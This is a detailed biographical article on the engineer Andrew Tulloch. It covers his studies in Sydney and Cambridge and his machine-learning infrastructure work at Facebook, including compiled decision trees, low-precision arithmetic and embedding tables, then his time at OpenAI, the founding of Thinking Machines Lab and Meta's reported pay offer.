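# Andrew Tulloch: his career in machine learning from Sydney and Cambridge to Facebook, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Meta

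## Mathematics, finance and first work at Facebook, 2007 to 2015

Andrew Tulloch is an Australian engineer and researcher who builds the software that trains and runs large machine learning models. He spent about eleven years at Facebook (now Meta), then worked at OpenAI and co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. He became widely known in August 2025, when, according to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered him a pay package worth up to $1.5 billion, a description Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". He first refused, then joined Meta some months later, and left for Anthropic in September 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026).

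A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Inference means running the trained model to get an output, such as a prediction or a reply. *Faster Real-Time Classification Using Compilation*, a University of Washington report by Bernstein, Dixon and Levy, divides the work between two programs, a "learner" that turns labelled examples into a model and a "predictor" that applies the model to new data.

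Machine learning infrastructure is the software and hardware used to train models and to make predictions with them (inference), as distinct from the design of the models. Slides from Facebook place training offline and inference online. Training a complex model can take hours, while a prediction has to come back in milliseconds, according to Facebook's *Evaluating boosted decision trees for billions of users* (2017). Most of Tulloch's early public work is about making predictions faster.

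### Sydney, Goldman Sachs and Cambridge

Tulloch grew up in Perth and studied mathematics at the University of Sydney and the University of Cambridge, according to his personal page. IQ.wiki dates his Sydney degree, a Bachelor of Science in Advanced Mathematics with first-class honours, to 2007–2011.

The University of Sydney's *Prizes and Scholarships 2010* lists Tulloch as the holder of the K. E. Bullen Scholarship No. I, which the School of Mathematics and Statistics awards to students entering honours in applied mathematics (a fourth year of advanced study) for their results in senior mathematics and statistics. The university's *Prizes and Scholarships 2011–2012* lists him as the winner of both the K. E. Bullen Memorial Prize, for proficiency in applied mathematics honours, and the Joye Prize, for the most outstanding student finishing honours in applied mathematics, pure mathematics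 or mathematical statistics.

According to IQ.wiki, Tulloch also won a University Medal and a prize for the highest grade average in the Faculty of Science. Neither appears in the school's lists, but those lists cover the school's own awards, so the absence is only weak evidence against the claim. The medal is plausible for a winner of the Joye Prize, though the source is a secondary profile.

There is less evidence for his time at Cambridge. According to IQ.wiki, Tulloch took Part III of the Mathematical Tripos at Trinity College in 2013–14, passed with distinction and won a college prize for his examination results. TopUniversities describes Part III as a master's-level course with around 280 students a year. Students from other universities work towards a Master of Advanced Study and can apply through a Mathematical Statistics stream, which is probably why his profiles list a master's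 degree in mathematical statistics. Outsiders cannot check the distinction in the Cambridge University Reporter's *Class-Lists 2013–14* (2014), which only current staff and students of the university can open. The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*, another secondary profile, also lists "ongoing doctoral studies" at the University of California, Berkeley, which his personal page does not mention.

According to both profiles, Tulloch worked as a strategist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs from November 2010 to February 2012. IQ.wiki says the job was in Sydney, and that he designed currency, commodity and credit derivatives and developed statistical arbitrage strategies. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Statistical arbitrage uses statistics to bet that prices will return to a relationship they have kept in the past. Neither profile explains why the dates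 overlap with his honours year, but he may have worked part-time or begun with an internship.

His start date at Facebook is harder to establish. The Org lists him there continuously from April 2012 to September 2023, always as a distinguished engineer, a senior rank that he can hardly have held on arrival. That period includes his Cambridge course, which ran from autumn 2013 to summer 2014. He may have taken leave, resigned and come back, or kept working for the company in some form while he studied, but the public record does not show which. The usual figure of eleven years at Facebook doesn't resolve this, because eleven years and five months, less one academic year, still rounds to eleven. The dates of his public code are firmer, and they place the three pieces of work described below between December 2013 and March 2014, in the middle of the Cambridge year.

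### Boosted trees and the cost of a prediction

All but one of those pieces are about decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a sequence of yes-or-no tests to its input. Each test is at a node, and its result leads either to another node or to a leaf, which holds a number.

One tree is usually a weak predictor, so engineers combine many. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each trained to reduce the error left by the trees before it, as Amazon Science's *Speeding training of decision trees* explains. The prediction is then a scaled sum of the trees' outputs. *Sub-microsecond xgboost inference* (2026) gives an example with two trees, a starting value of 0 and a scaling factor (the learning rate) of 0.1. An input that reaches a leaf worth 0.10 in the first tree and a leaf worth 0.28 in the second scores 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.28)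 = 0.038.

Facebook used models of this kind to predict which advertisements people would click, at a time when the site had over 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), which Tulloch did not write, describes a system that fed the output of decision trees into logistic regression, a simpler model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The combination beat either method alone by more than 3 per cent.

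Serving such a model takes a lot of computation. Facebook's later tests on notifications used 256 trees with 32 leaves each and ranked about 1,000 candidates at a time. If the trees are balanced, each path has five questions, so ranking one batch requires answering 256 × 5 × 1,000 questions, or about 1.3 million.

### Three ways to store a tree

On 2 December 2013 Tulloch published the article "The Performance of Decision Tree Evaluation Strategies" on his own site. *Growing Cache Friendly Decision Trees*, by the Yelp engineers Gupta and Johnston, later cited it for the two main alternatives to the textbook way of storing a tree, the flat array and the compiled tree.

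A small example shows the difference. Suppose a tree estimates the chance that someone will open a notification, from the number of notifications the person has clicked today, the number of likes on the story, and the hours since the last visit. In the textbook version every node is a separate record in memory, and it holds the addresses (pointers) of its two children:

```
A: clicks <= 3?   yes -> address of B   no -> address of C
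B: likes <= 10?   yes -> address of D   no -> address of E
C: hours <= 24?   yes -> address of F   no -> address of G
D: 0.01    E: 0.05    F: 0.30    G: 0.20
```

For a person with 5 clicks, a story with 2 likes, and 30 hours since the last visit, the program takes six steps at node A: it checks whether A is a leaf, reads which feature the node tests, reads that feature from the input, reads the threshold, compares the two, and reads the address of the chosen child. The answer is no, so it goes to C and takes six more steps. The answer is no again, so it goes to G and takes two: it checks that G is a leaf and reads the value, 0.20. The total is fourteen steps.

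Waiting for memory matters more than the number of steps. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, which it fills in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. A, C and G may not be near one another in memory, so each may require a separate read from the much slower main memory. These reads cannot overlap, because the program has to read A to find the location of C. Gupta and Johnston note that because there is so little work to do at each node, the program spends a large share of its running time following pointers.

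A flat array needs no pointers. The program stores the nodes side by side in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, numbered from 0 to 6, and finds the children of node *i* at positions 2*i* + 1 and 2*i* + 2. For the same input, it visits positions 0, 2 and 6. It still takes fourteen steps, but it calculates each child's position instead of reading an address. Each node uses four bytes for the feature number and four for the threshold or leaf value, so the whole tree takes 56 bytes and can fit in a single cache block.

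Compiling the tree goes further and turns the model itself into a program:

```
if (clicks <= 3) {
    if (likes <= 10) return 0.01; else return 0.05;
} else {
    if (hours <= 24) return 0.30; else return 0.20;
}
```

For the same person, the program takes five steps instead of fourteen: it reads the clicks, compares them with 3, reads the hours, compares them with 24, and returns 0.20. The thresholds are now constants in the program, and it doesn't have to look up nodes or check for leaves. Processors also predict the outcome of a test and start on the likely next instruction before the test is finished. A general tree-walking loop uses the same test for every node, which makes the outcome hard to predict. In compiled code each node has its own test, and many of these tests nearly always have the same outcome.

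In a deep tree, a flat array ordered level by level still scatters a single path across memory, so Gupta and Johnston placed each node's likelier child directly after it. Because most people do not click on most advertisements, about 95 per cent of moves in their data went to the neighbouring node. Their average time for one prediction was 1,202 microseconds with pointers, 537 with a flat array, and 172 with the reordered and compressed array, though the pointer figure came from an older benchmark. Compiled code, the other alternative, grows with the model and can overflow the part of the cache that holds instructions. Facebook's engineers therefore ran all the candidates through one group of trees before moving on to the next. Their model ran twice as fast with plain compilation as with a flat array, and five times as fast once they added this and other refinements.

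### sklearn-compiledtrees

In March 2014 Tulloch released the compiled approach as a free package, sklearn-compiledtrees, for users of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library for Python. *Scikit-Learn Compiled Trees*, published under his GitHub username, ajtulloch (2014), describes the method. Users add one line to their program, and the package generates code for the trees in a trained scikit-learn model, compiles it, and loads the result into the running program.

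He measured random forest predictions at 5 to 8 times their former speed, and boosted tree predictions at 1.5 to 3 times. The benchmark used artificial data with 1,000 examples and 50 features, and models of up to 300 trees. Tulloch attributed the smaller gain to scikit-learn's existing optimised routine for boosted trees. The larger gain therefore partly reflects how slow the library's random forests were in 2014, and would not carry over to a faster starting point. The first release handled only regression trees with a single output, and Linux and Windows users had to make changes, according to its PyPI page, *Compiled scikit-learn decision trees for faster evaluation*.

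Bernstein and colleagues had proposed the idea before Tulloch, who pointed his readers to their report. They observed that a predictor is in effect an interpreter, a program that works through another program's instructions one at a time, and that a compiler could replace it. Their compiled trees ran more than twice as fast as the originals on one public data set, more than three times as fast on another, and 1.9 times as fast on Prefab, a research system that recognises buttons and menus from the pixels on a screen. Tulloch contributed a teaching article with benchmarks in C++, and a package that people could install and use with a library they already had.

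Later tools took the technique much further. *lleaves* (2021) compiles models from LightGBM, a widely used library for boosted trees, and supports all of that library's standard features. It translates each tree into the intermediate language of LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, which then optimizes the code for the processor in use. In one demonstration, prediction time fell from 9.7 seconds to 0.4, and the tool's developer reports speedups of 10 to 30 times over LightGBM on models ranging from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 trees. These figures cannot be fairly compared with Tulloch's, because the baseline is a different library and the demonstration used several processor threads. *Treebeard*, by Prasad, Rajendra and colleagues, presents a compiler that tailors the generated code to each model, and the same team's *SilvanForge* extended the work to graphics processors.

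### A repair to scikit-learn

Tulloch's other contribution to scikit-learn in this period concerned isotonic regression, a method that fits data with a line that may rise or stay level but never fall. It is often used to turn a model's raw scores into probabilities. The standard algorithm goes through the points in order and, wherever a value drops below the one before it, replaces both with their average. The sequence 1, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.

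Isotonic regression can be done in time proportional to the number of points, but scikit-learn's version took time roughly proportional to the square of that number. Tulloch traced the problem to an operation in the main loop that removed an item from an array (*bench_isotonic.py*). Each removal can force the computer to shift everything after the item, so a single removal may take as long as a pass over the whole data set. His rewrite avoided the removals and ran about 7 times faster on 1,000 points, 30 times faster on 10,000 and 250 times faster on 100,000, as expected when a linear method replaces a quadratic one. He called the improvements "surprisingly high" and wrote that the library's existing tests had caught mistakes in his first attempts. Isotonic regression code he saved online on 9 March 2014 suggests that the work dates from about that month (ajtulloch, 2014). In scikit-learn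 1.2.1, a much later release, the file still lists him as one of three authors, with Varoquaux and Lee (*_isotonic.pyx*).

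## Building deep learning systems at Facebook, 2016 to 2023

Tulloch had made decision trees faster by changing how a program stored and ran them. In his later years at Facebook he worked on speeding up neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Each layer is made up of weighted sums, or dot products, which multiply each number in one list by its partner in another and add up the results. Park, Naumov and colleagues (2018) reported in *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* that one image classifier at Facebook needed 8 billion multiply-and-add steps for a single picture.

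Tulloch co-wrote at least six research papers from 2017 to 2021. They had between two authors, on a paper about phones, and 53.

### One-bit arithmetic on phones

Facebook wanted phones to run some vision models themselves, so that camera features would respond quickly and depend less on the network, but many of its users had slow phones. Low-precision arithmetic saves memory and time by storing and computing a model's numbers with fewer than the usual 32 bits each, though the model loses some accuracy. *High performance ultra-low-precision convolutions on mobile devices* (Tulloch and Jia, 2017) presented software for models that use fewer than four bits per number, and in the extreme case only one.

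A single bit can represent +1 (stored as 1) or -1 (stored as 0). Take two lists of eight entries:

```
x:           +1 -1 +1 +1 -1 -1 +1 -1
y:           +1 +1 +1 -1 -1 -1 +1 +1
x as bits:    1  0  1  1  0  0  1  0
y as bits:    1  1  1  0  0  0  1  1
different:    0  1  0  1  0  0  0  1
```

Where two entries agree, their product is +1, and where they differ it is -1. Five agreements and three differences give a dot product of 5 - 3 = 2. In general, two lists of length *n* with *d* differences have a dot product of (*n* - *d*) - *d*, or *n* - 2*d*, so the computer only has to find *d*. One instruction, exclusive or (XOR), marks the bits that differ, and another counts the marks. No multiplication remains, and the program packs the bits into blocks of 128 that the processor can handle together. (The formula in the paper has XNOR, which marks the bits that agree, but the text correctly names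 XOR.)

Numbers with more bits take several passes. A two-bit number is a low bit plus twice a high bit, so with bits worth +1 or -1 it can be -3, -1, 1 or 3. The dot product of two lists of these numbers is the sum of four one-bit dot products multiplied by 1, 2, 2 and 4. For the lists (3, -1) and (1, -3), the four one-bit results are -2, 0, 0 and 2, and the sum is -2 + 4 × 2 = 6, the same as 3 × 1 + (-1) × (-3). Three-bit inputs and three-bit weights need nine passes.

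Tulloch and Jia tested two cheap processors, a 1.2 GHz Cortex-A7 and a 1.4 GHz Cortex-A53. In theory, the A7 can do 2 operations per clock cycle on 32-bit numbers, 2.5 on 8-bit numbers or 42 on single bits. The A53 can do 8, 5.3 or 85 respectively. They timed convolution layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image and take a dot product at each position. The tests used 1×1 and 3×3 grids and a range of image sizes. Their code ran 4 to 20 times as fast as the best 32-bit or 8-bit alternative. They had made the 32-bit library used in the comparison about 20 per cent faster on common layers, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

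The charts compare the rates of one-bit and ordinary operations. A model with two-bit inputs and two-bit weights needs four passes and would keep only about a quarter of the gain, so the smallest gains would disappear. Tulloch and Jia gave no figures for lost accuracy, but they remarked that in small experiments they had difficulty getting a two-bit network to match its 32-bit version, and that retraining it in stages, with fewer bits at each stage, recovered the loss. The paper is good evidence that the arithmetic was fast on old phones, but it doesn't show whether a given product could tolerate the lower precision.

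### Eight bits in everyday use

*Machine Learning at Facebook* (2019), by Wu, Brooks, Tulloch and 23 others, surveyed the phones that ran Facebook's neural network software. It covered over a billion devices with more than two thousand different chips, and the most common chip had less than 4 per cent of the market. The A7 and A53 designs together made up more than 63 per cent of the main processors. On the median Android phone, the graphics processor was no more powerful than the main processor, so nearly all Android phones ran neural networks on the main processor.

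For everyday use, Facebook's engineers often stored each number in eight bits. To convert a list, a program records the smallest value *b* and divides the range into 255 equal steps of size *s*. Each number *x* becomes the whole number nearest to (*x* - *b*)/*s*. In a list that runs from -1 to 1.55, the step is 0.01, so 0.234 becomes 123, which converts back to 0.23.

Wu and colleagues found that using eight bits instead of 32 did not always make a model faster. A model that separated people from their background ran slower at eight bits because the 32-bit code used a mathematical shortcut for 3×3 convolutions that the 8-bit code could not use. A model based on ShuffleNet, a compact image network that spends much of its time waiting for memory, ran substantially faster at eight bits.

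In data centres, the engineers usually accepted an accuracy change of less than 1 per cent. Park, Tulloch and 26 co-authors converted ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to eight bits, which lowered its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points to 75.6 per cent. They used a separate scale for each small group of weights, simulated the rounding during training, and left the most sensitive layers in a more precise format. They also split off the unusually large weights, often fewer than one in a thousand, and computed those separately. With that split, ResNet-50 ran 1.7 times as fast as with Intel's 32-bit library.

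Specialists wrote this code and tuned it by hand for each type of chip. In *TVM @ FB*, a talk from about the end of 2018, Tulloch described an alternative he had worked on since June. This was TVM, an open-source compiler that translates a neural network into code for a particular chip, much as his scikit-learn package had done for decision trees. He called the existing approaches "unsustainable" because there were more and more kinds of chip and number formats. He wanted TVM to beat Facebook's production code first on server vision models, then on phones. He was also adding the operations it needed for ranking posts and advertisements, which involved "many trillions" of predictions a day. Support for one-, two- and four-bit numbers was still on his list of ideas for discussion, a year after the phone paper.

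### Training on many chips

Tulloch also worked on training. In 2017 he and eight others published *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017), which describes how they cut the training time of ResNet-50 from 29 hours to one. They used 256 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, instead of eight. Each GPU held a full copy of the model and worked on its own share of a batch of images. The GPUs then combined their results and made the same change to every copy.

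Using more GPUs raised the batch size from 256 images to 8,192, so the model was updated fewer times in each pass through the data. To compensate, the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in proportion to the batch size. If the model barely changes over 32 small updates, one update 32 times as large has nearly the same effect. The model changes too quickly for this to hold at the start of training, so they raised the rate gradually over the first five passes. Accuracy matched that of the run with 256-image batches. Training on 32 times as many GPUs was 29 times as fast, an efficiency of about 90 per cent. Accuracy fell rapidly when batches exceeded roughly 8,000 images.

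Copying the whole model was easy because ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters, or 100 megabytes. Facebook's recommendation models, which predict the posts, videos or advertisements a user will respond to, were thousands of times larger.

### Embedding tables

Most of that size comes from embedding tables. A user's ID number carries no useful information by itself, since user 5,001 need not resemble user 5,002. An embedding table therefore stores a row of numbers for each user, post or other item, and training adjusts those numbers. To score a post, the model fetches the rows for the user and the post. It may also fetch the rows for all the pages the user follows and add them together. It then passes these numbers, along with ordinary measurements such as the age of the post, through a neural network that estimates the chance of a click.

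A table with one billion rows of 128 numbers, at four bytes each, takes 512 gigabytes. The GPUs that Facebook used in 2021 had 40 gigabytes each, so the table would need 13 of them. At two bytes per number, it takes 256 gigabytes and would need seven. Training needs more memory because AdaGrad, a common method, keeps a running total for every parameter to decide how far to move it, which doubles the 512 gigabytes. Keeping one total per row instead adds only 4 gigabytes.

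Low precision is riskier in training than in inference because rounding errors can build up. If storable values are 0.01 apart and a training update is +0.002, rounding to the nearest value cancels the update every time. Stochastic rounding moves the number up a full step 20 per cent of the time, so the average change is still 0.002.

Yang, Huang and colleagues, with Tulloch as the last of five authors, added a second remedy in *Mixed-Precision Embedding Using a Cache* (2020). They kept most rows in low precision and held the most frequently or most recently used ones at 32 bits in a small cache. This works because some rows are used far more than others. In a public data set of advertising clicks, fewer than 20 per cent of the rows in each large table received more than 80 per cent of the lookups. On that data, 8-bit tables with stochastic rounding reduced the model's accuracy by 0.077 per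 cent, above the team's limit of 0.02 per cent. Adding a cache 5 per cent the size of the table removed the loss, and memory use was still only a third of the original.

The effect was greater on a Facebook model more than ten times as large. Four-bit tables worsened its prediction score by 5.2 per cent with stochastic rounding, and training failed without it. Adding a 1 per cent cache prevented the worsening and still reduced memory use more than sevenfold. Yang and colleagues simulated the four-bit format on GPUs and calculated the memory saving. They measured the 16 per cent gain in training speed directly, but with a 16-bit version, so the two results do not describe a single working system.

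### Dividing the tables

Even compressed tables can outgrow a single chip. Mudigere, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models*, described Neo, a training system that spreads them over many. Neo can treat each table in one of four ways:

- It can put the whole table on one GPU. This needs the least communication, but the table has to fit, and some GPUs may end up with much more work than others.
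- It can split the table by rows, for example with users 1 to 500 million on one GPU and the rest on another. This suits huge tables. When an input needs rows from both, each GPU adds up its own rows and the system combines the partial sums, so communication grows with the number of GPUs.
- It can split the table by columns, so that one GPU holds the first 64 numbers of every row and another holds the last 64. This spreads the work more finely, but every request has to go to both GPUs.
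- It can copy a small table to every GPU. Lookups then need no communication, but the GPUs have to combine their changes after each step.

The software chooses between the options by estimating the load each would create, based on the size of the messages and the amount of data each GPU has to read. One simple method then assigns the pieces in order from the largest load to the smallest, giving each to the GPU with the smallest total load so far.

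Mudigere and colleagues tested three models that Facebook had in service, on 128 GPUs:

| Model | Parameters | Embedding tables | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 793 billion | thousands | 1.2 million |
| F | 12 trillion | tens | 1.7 million |
| I | 332 billion | hundreds | 3.4 million |

Model F is the largest but does little calculation per example, and the hard part was fitting it into memory. Its twelve trillion parameters, at four bytes each, plus a running total for each one, would have taken 96 terabytes. Using two-byte numbers and keeping one total per row reduced this to 24 terabytes, which just fitted when the GPUs' memory served as a cache for the larger, slower memory of the host machines. With model A, the problem was spreading the work evenly across the GPUs. Dividing its tables better raised speed by 20 per cent. Storing the tables as two-byte numbers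 added another 20 per cent by leaving room to spread the work more evenly, and shortening the messages between GPUs added almost 30 per cent.

The best-known result is a 40-fold speedup, which was measured on model A, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the 12-trillion-parameter model. The baseline was an older system without GPUs that used 45 servers to store parameters and 15 to train. The speedup therefore comes from new chips, a new network and new software, not only from the way Neo divides tables. The comparison still mattered to Facebook because the old system could not grow further without harming the model. Its machines updated the parameters without waiting for one another, so adding machines meant that a larger share of updates relied on out-of-date values.

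### Rank and individual contribution

Tulloch says on the forum Hacker News that he was a distinguished engineer. His slides from about 2018 list him as a research scientist, so he may have reached the higher rank later, but the title on a slide may not show his internal grade.

Most of the evidence connecting Tulloch with PyTorch, Meta's open-source machine learning library, comes from shared projects. The ResNet-50 work ran on Caffe2, an earlier Facebook library that the company began merging into PyTorch in 2018. Neo ran on PyTorch itself, and the Neo team released its code for embedding tables through FBGEMM, a library of fast low-precision routines that works with PyTorch. These projects don't show which parts Tulloch wrote. The phone paper and the TVM talk are the best evidence of his own work. He is fifth of 53 authors on the Neo paper, after three colleagues listed as equal contributors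 and one from Carnegie Mellon University, which suggests that he contributed substantially.

Both lines of work have since become part of standard tools. Meta widely uses TorchRec, PyTorch's library for recommendation models, which includes ready-made ways to divide embedding tables. FBGEMM now also includes 8-bit floating-point routines for generative AI, according to PyTorch's *The FBGEMM Project Homepage*.

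## OpenAI and the founding of Thinking Machines Lab, 2023 to 2025

Tulloch left Meta in September 2023 and joined OpenAI the next month, according to The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*. He worked there on machine learning systems and pretraining until November 2024. OpenAI had first tried to hire him more than seven years earlier.

### A first approach in 2016

In February 2016, when OpenAI was a ten-week-old non-profit, co-founder Greg Brockman emailed fellow co-founder Elon Musk for advice on pay. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it and says that its compiler checked every email for accuracy.

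Brockman wrote that Tulloch was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock that he would receive over time. OpenAI was offering new recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, so he stood to lose roughly $500,000 a year. Recruits could take the bonus as shares in Musk's SpaceX or in Y Combinator, a startup investor, and Brockman thought the Y Combinator shares might be worth about $750,000 after eight years. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes", but the pay cut worried him. Brockman asked whether to hold firm if Tulloch tried to negotiate, and Musk replied, "Let's go higher."

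In the *Wall Street Journal* report *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, Jin and Hagey (2025) say only that Tulloch did not join then. They also write that he worked at Facebook for 18 months before Cambridge and joined its AI research group in California afterwards, which suggests that The Org's unbroken dates for Facebook omit a gap.

### What pretraining involves

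A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, the usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability, 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to 0.69. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. Later stages, called post-training, make the model follow instructions and hold a conversation.

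Running this on thousands of GPUs is largely a systems problem. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so just holding it in memory would require 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Some of Facebook's recommendation models were larger, but each prediction used only a few rows of their tables. A language model uses a large share of its parameters for every token, and in the simplest designs it uses all of them. The GPUs therefore do much more calculation per example and have to exchange partial results constantly.

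Hardware failures also matter more. If each of 10,000 GPUs fails on average once in five years, one of them fails about every four and a half hours, and the rest may have to stop because they depend on its results. Engineers limit the damage by saving the state of the model at intervals. If they save every hour, each failure wastes half an hour on average, or about 11 per cent of the running time. Saving every ten minutes reduces the waste to about 2 per cent, though each save also takes time.

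The GPUs also need a steady supply of data. The system has to prepare the next batch of text before the GPUs finish the current one, and give different text to groups of GPUs that work on separate copies of the model. After a failure, it has to resume at the right place, or training will repeat or skip some text.

### Three models and their credits

On his personal page, Tulloch writes that he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. OpenAI's published credits list him for all three, though each gives less detail than the last.

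| Model | Release date | Tulloch's credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Data systems lead, and a core contributor on language |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | One of 22 "foundational contributors" |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | A name in a long alphabetical list without roles |

GPT-4o, which handles sound and images as well as text, is the only one released while he was there, as the date on OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) shows. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists him as the sole data systems lead in a group called Platform. The group's other leads handled kernels (the routines that do the arithmetic on a GPU), distributing the model across chips, hardware health, and the supercomputers. OpenAI does not define "data systems", but it credits other people with acquiring the data and preparing it for pretraining, so Tulloch was probably responsible for the software that stores the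 data and delivers it to the GPUs.

Tulloch's most prominent credit at OpenAI is for GPT-4.5, as one of 22 foundational contributors. Five of the 22, including Tulloch, had led parts of Platform for GPT-4o, so the category evidently covers infrastructure as well as model design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes the model as the company's largest yet and attributes its gains to more computing power, more data, and changes to its design and training. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 36.7 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, scored 87.3 per cent. GPT-4.5 was also so expensive to run that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers.

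Tulloch does not appear in OpenAI's credits for o1, a reasoning model. For o3, a later reasoning model, OpenAI (2025) used about ten times as much computing power as before for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Tulloch may have contributed to o3 through pretraining or shared infrastructure, since reasoning models start from a pretrained model, but he left OpenAI five months before o3 came out.

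Tulloch was a member of the technical staff at OpenAI. Some news articles later mistakenly called him its former chief technology officer, a position Mira Murati had held, as Reuters reported.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024. By January 2025 she had recruited five former OpenAI employees to co-found a new company, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. John Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and helped design ChatGPT, Barret Zoph had been a vice-president for post-training, and Lilian Weng had been a vice-president for safety research. Tulloch and Luke Metz had been senior technical staff working on large-scale training infrastructure and evaluation systems. A former OpenAI employee explained the new company's appeal: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product." *Thinking Machines*, a page by Lightspeed, one of the company's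 investors, also lists Tulloch as a co-founder.

Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had 29 employees, including some from Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. Its stated aim was to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It planned to publish papers and code often, develop research and products together, and build models that handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and speech.

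Thinking Machines Lab promised an "empirical and iterative" approach to safety that combined research in advance with careful testing in real use. It intended to prevent misuse of its models while leaving users as much freedom as possible, and to share its methods for building safe systems. According to SiliconANGLE, it also planned to release code from its safety work and to use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. These intentions of a new company are weak evidence of Tulloch's own views on AI risk.

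In July 2025 the company raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. If the valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about a sixth of the company. The company had not released a product, and Jin and Hagey reported that even some investors did not know exactly what Murati was building. The investors were paying mainly for the team. Murati reportedly kept a deciding vote on the board, so a buyer would have needed her agreement.

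### Tinker

The company launched its first product, Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, on 1 October 2025. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Open-weight models are ones whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download.

The user chooses the model, supplies the training examples and decides how to train on them. For reinforcement learning, the user also supplies a way to score the model's answers. The training program itself can be short enough to run on a laptop. In simplified form:

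```
for batch in examples:
    forward_backward(batch)   # run the model, work out how to change it
    optim_step()              # make the change
save_state()                  # keep the result
sample(prompt)                # try out the new model
```

Each of the four commands goes to Thinking Machines Lab's computers, where Tinker spreads the model over as many GPUs as it needs, schedules the work alongside other customers' jobs, and recovers when a machine fails. Someone who rented GPUs directly would have to do all of this themselves. Simpler fine-tuning services also manage the hardware, but many accept only a data file and a few settings, which leaves researchers little room to try new training methods.

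Tinker keeps costs down with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that Rumage (2026), in *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, names as part of the service. The weights in a layer of a neural network form a table. Full fine-tuning can change every number in it. LoRA leaves the table as it is and adds a correction, which it builds by multiplying two much smaller tables. In the simplest case these are a single column and a single row:

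```
         3   0   1
    1    3   0   1
    2    6   0   2
    0    0   0   0
```

Here the column (1, 2, 0) and the row (3, 0, 1) produce a correction with nine entries from only six numbers. The saving grows with the size of the table. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a correction built from 16 columns and 16 rows needs only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Many customers can therefore share one copy of the original model, with a small correction stored for each. But the correction cannot take every form. In the example, every row is a multiple of (3, 0, 1). Because of this limit, LoRA can fall short of full fine-tuning when there is a lot of new material to learn.

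Tulloch probably worked on the infrastructure behind Tinker, but there is no public account of his role. Spreading models over many GPUs and keeping them running is close to his earlier work, and he stayed at the company until shortly after the launch, when he left for Meta. Job titles don't show who did what, because the company calls even its senior researchers "Member of Technical Staff", as Jin and Hagey note. The company released its own first model, Inkling, in July 2026, well after he had left. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company trained it from scratch rather than adapting another company's model.

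### Meta's offer

In 2025 Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals in generative AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting their employees directly. By August, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten. Jin and Hagey reported that Zuckerberg had offered to buy Thinking Machines Lab a few months earlier. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. Tulloch was his main target, and both Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, the new head of Meta's superintelligence lab, sent him repeated messages asking him to join.

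The *Journal*'s sources described a billion-dollar package that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years if Tulloch received top bonuses and Meta's stock performed extraordinarily well. That maximum would have averaged no more than $250 million a year.

The terms are not public, but a hypothetical example shows why such a figure is a maximum and not a salary. Suppose a company promises an employee shares worth $600 million at today's price and hands over a sixth of them each year for six years. Someone who leaves after two years gets a third of the shares, worth $200 million at that price. Someone who stays for all six and keeps the shares ends up with $300 million if the price has halved, or $1.2 billion if it has doubled, which is the figure a headline based on the best case would use.

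Jin and Hagey reported that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the *Journal*'s description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the value of any pay package depended on a rising share price. The *Journal* had attached the same condition to the $1.5 billion, so the dispute is over whether the offer was anywhere near a billion dollars. Stone gave no alternative figure in his published reply. He also said that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines Lab, which does not rule out an earlier approach.

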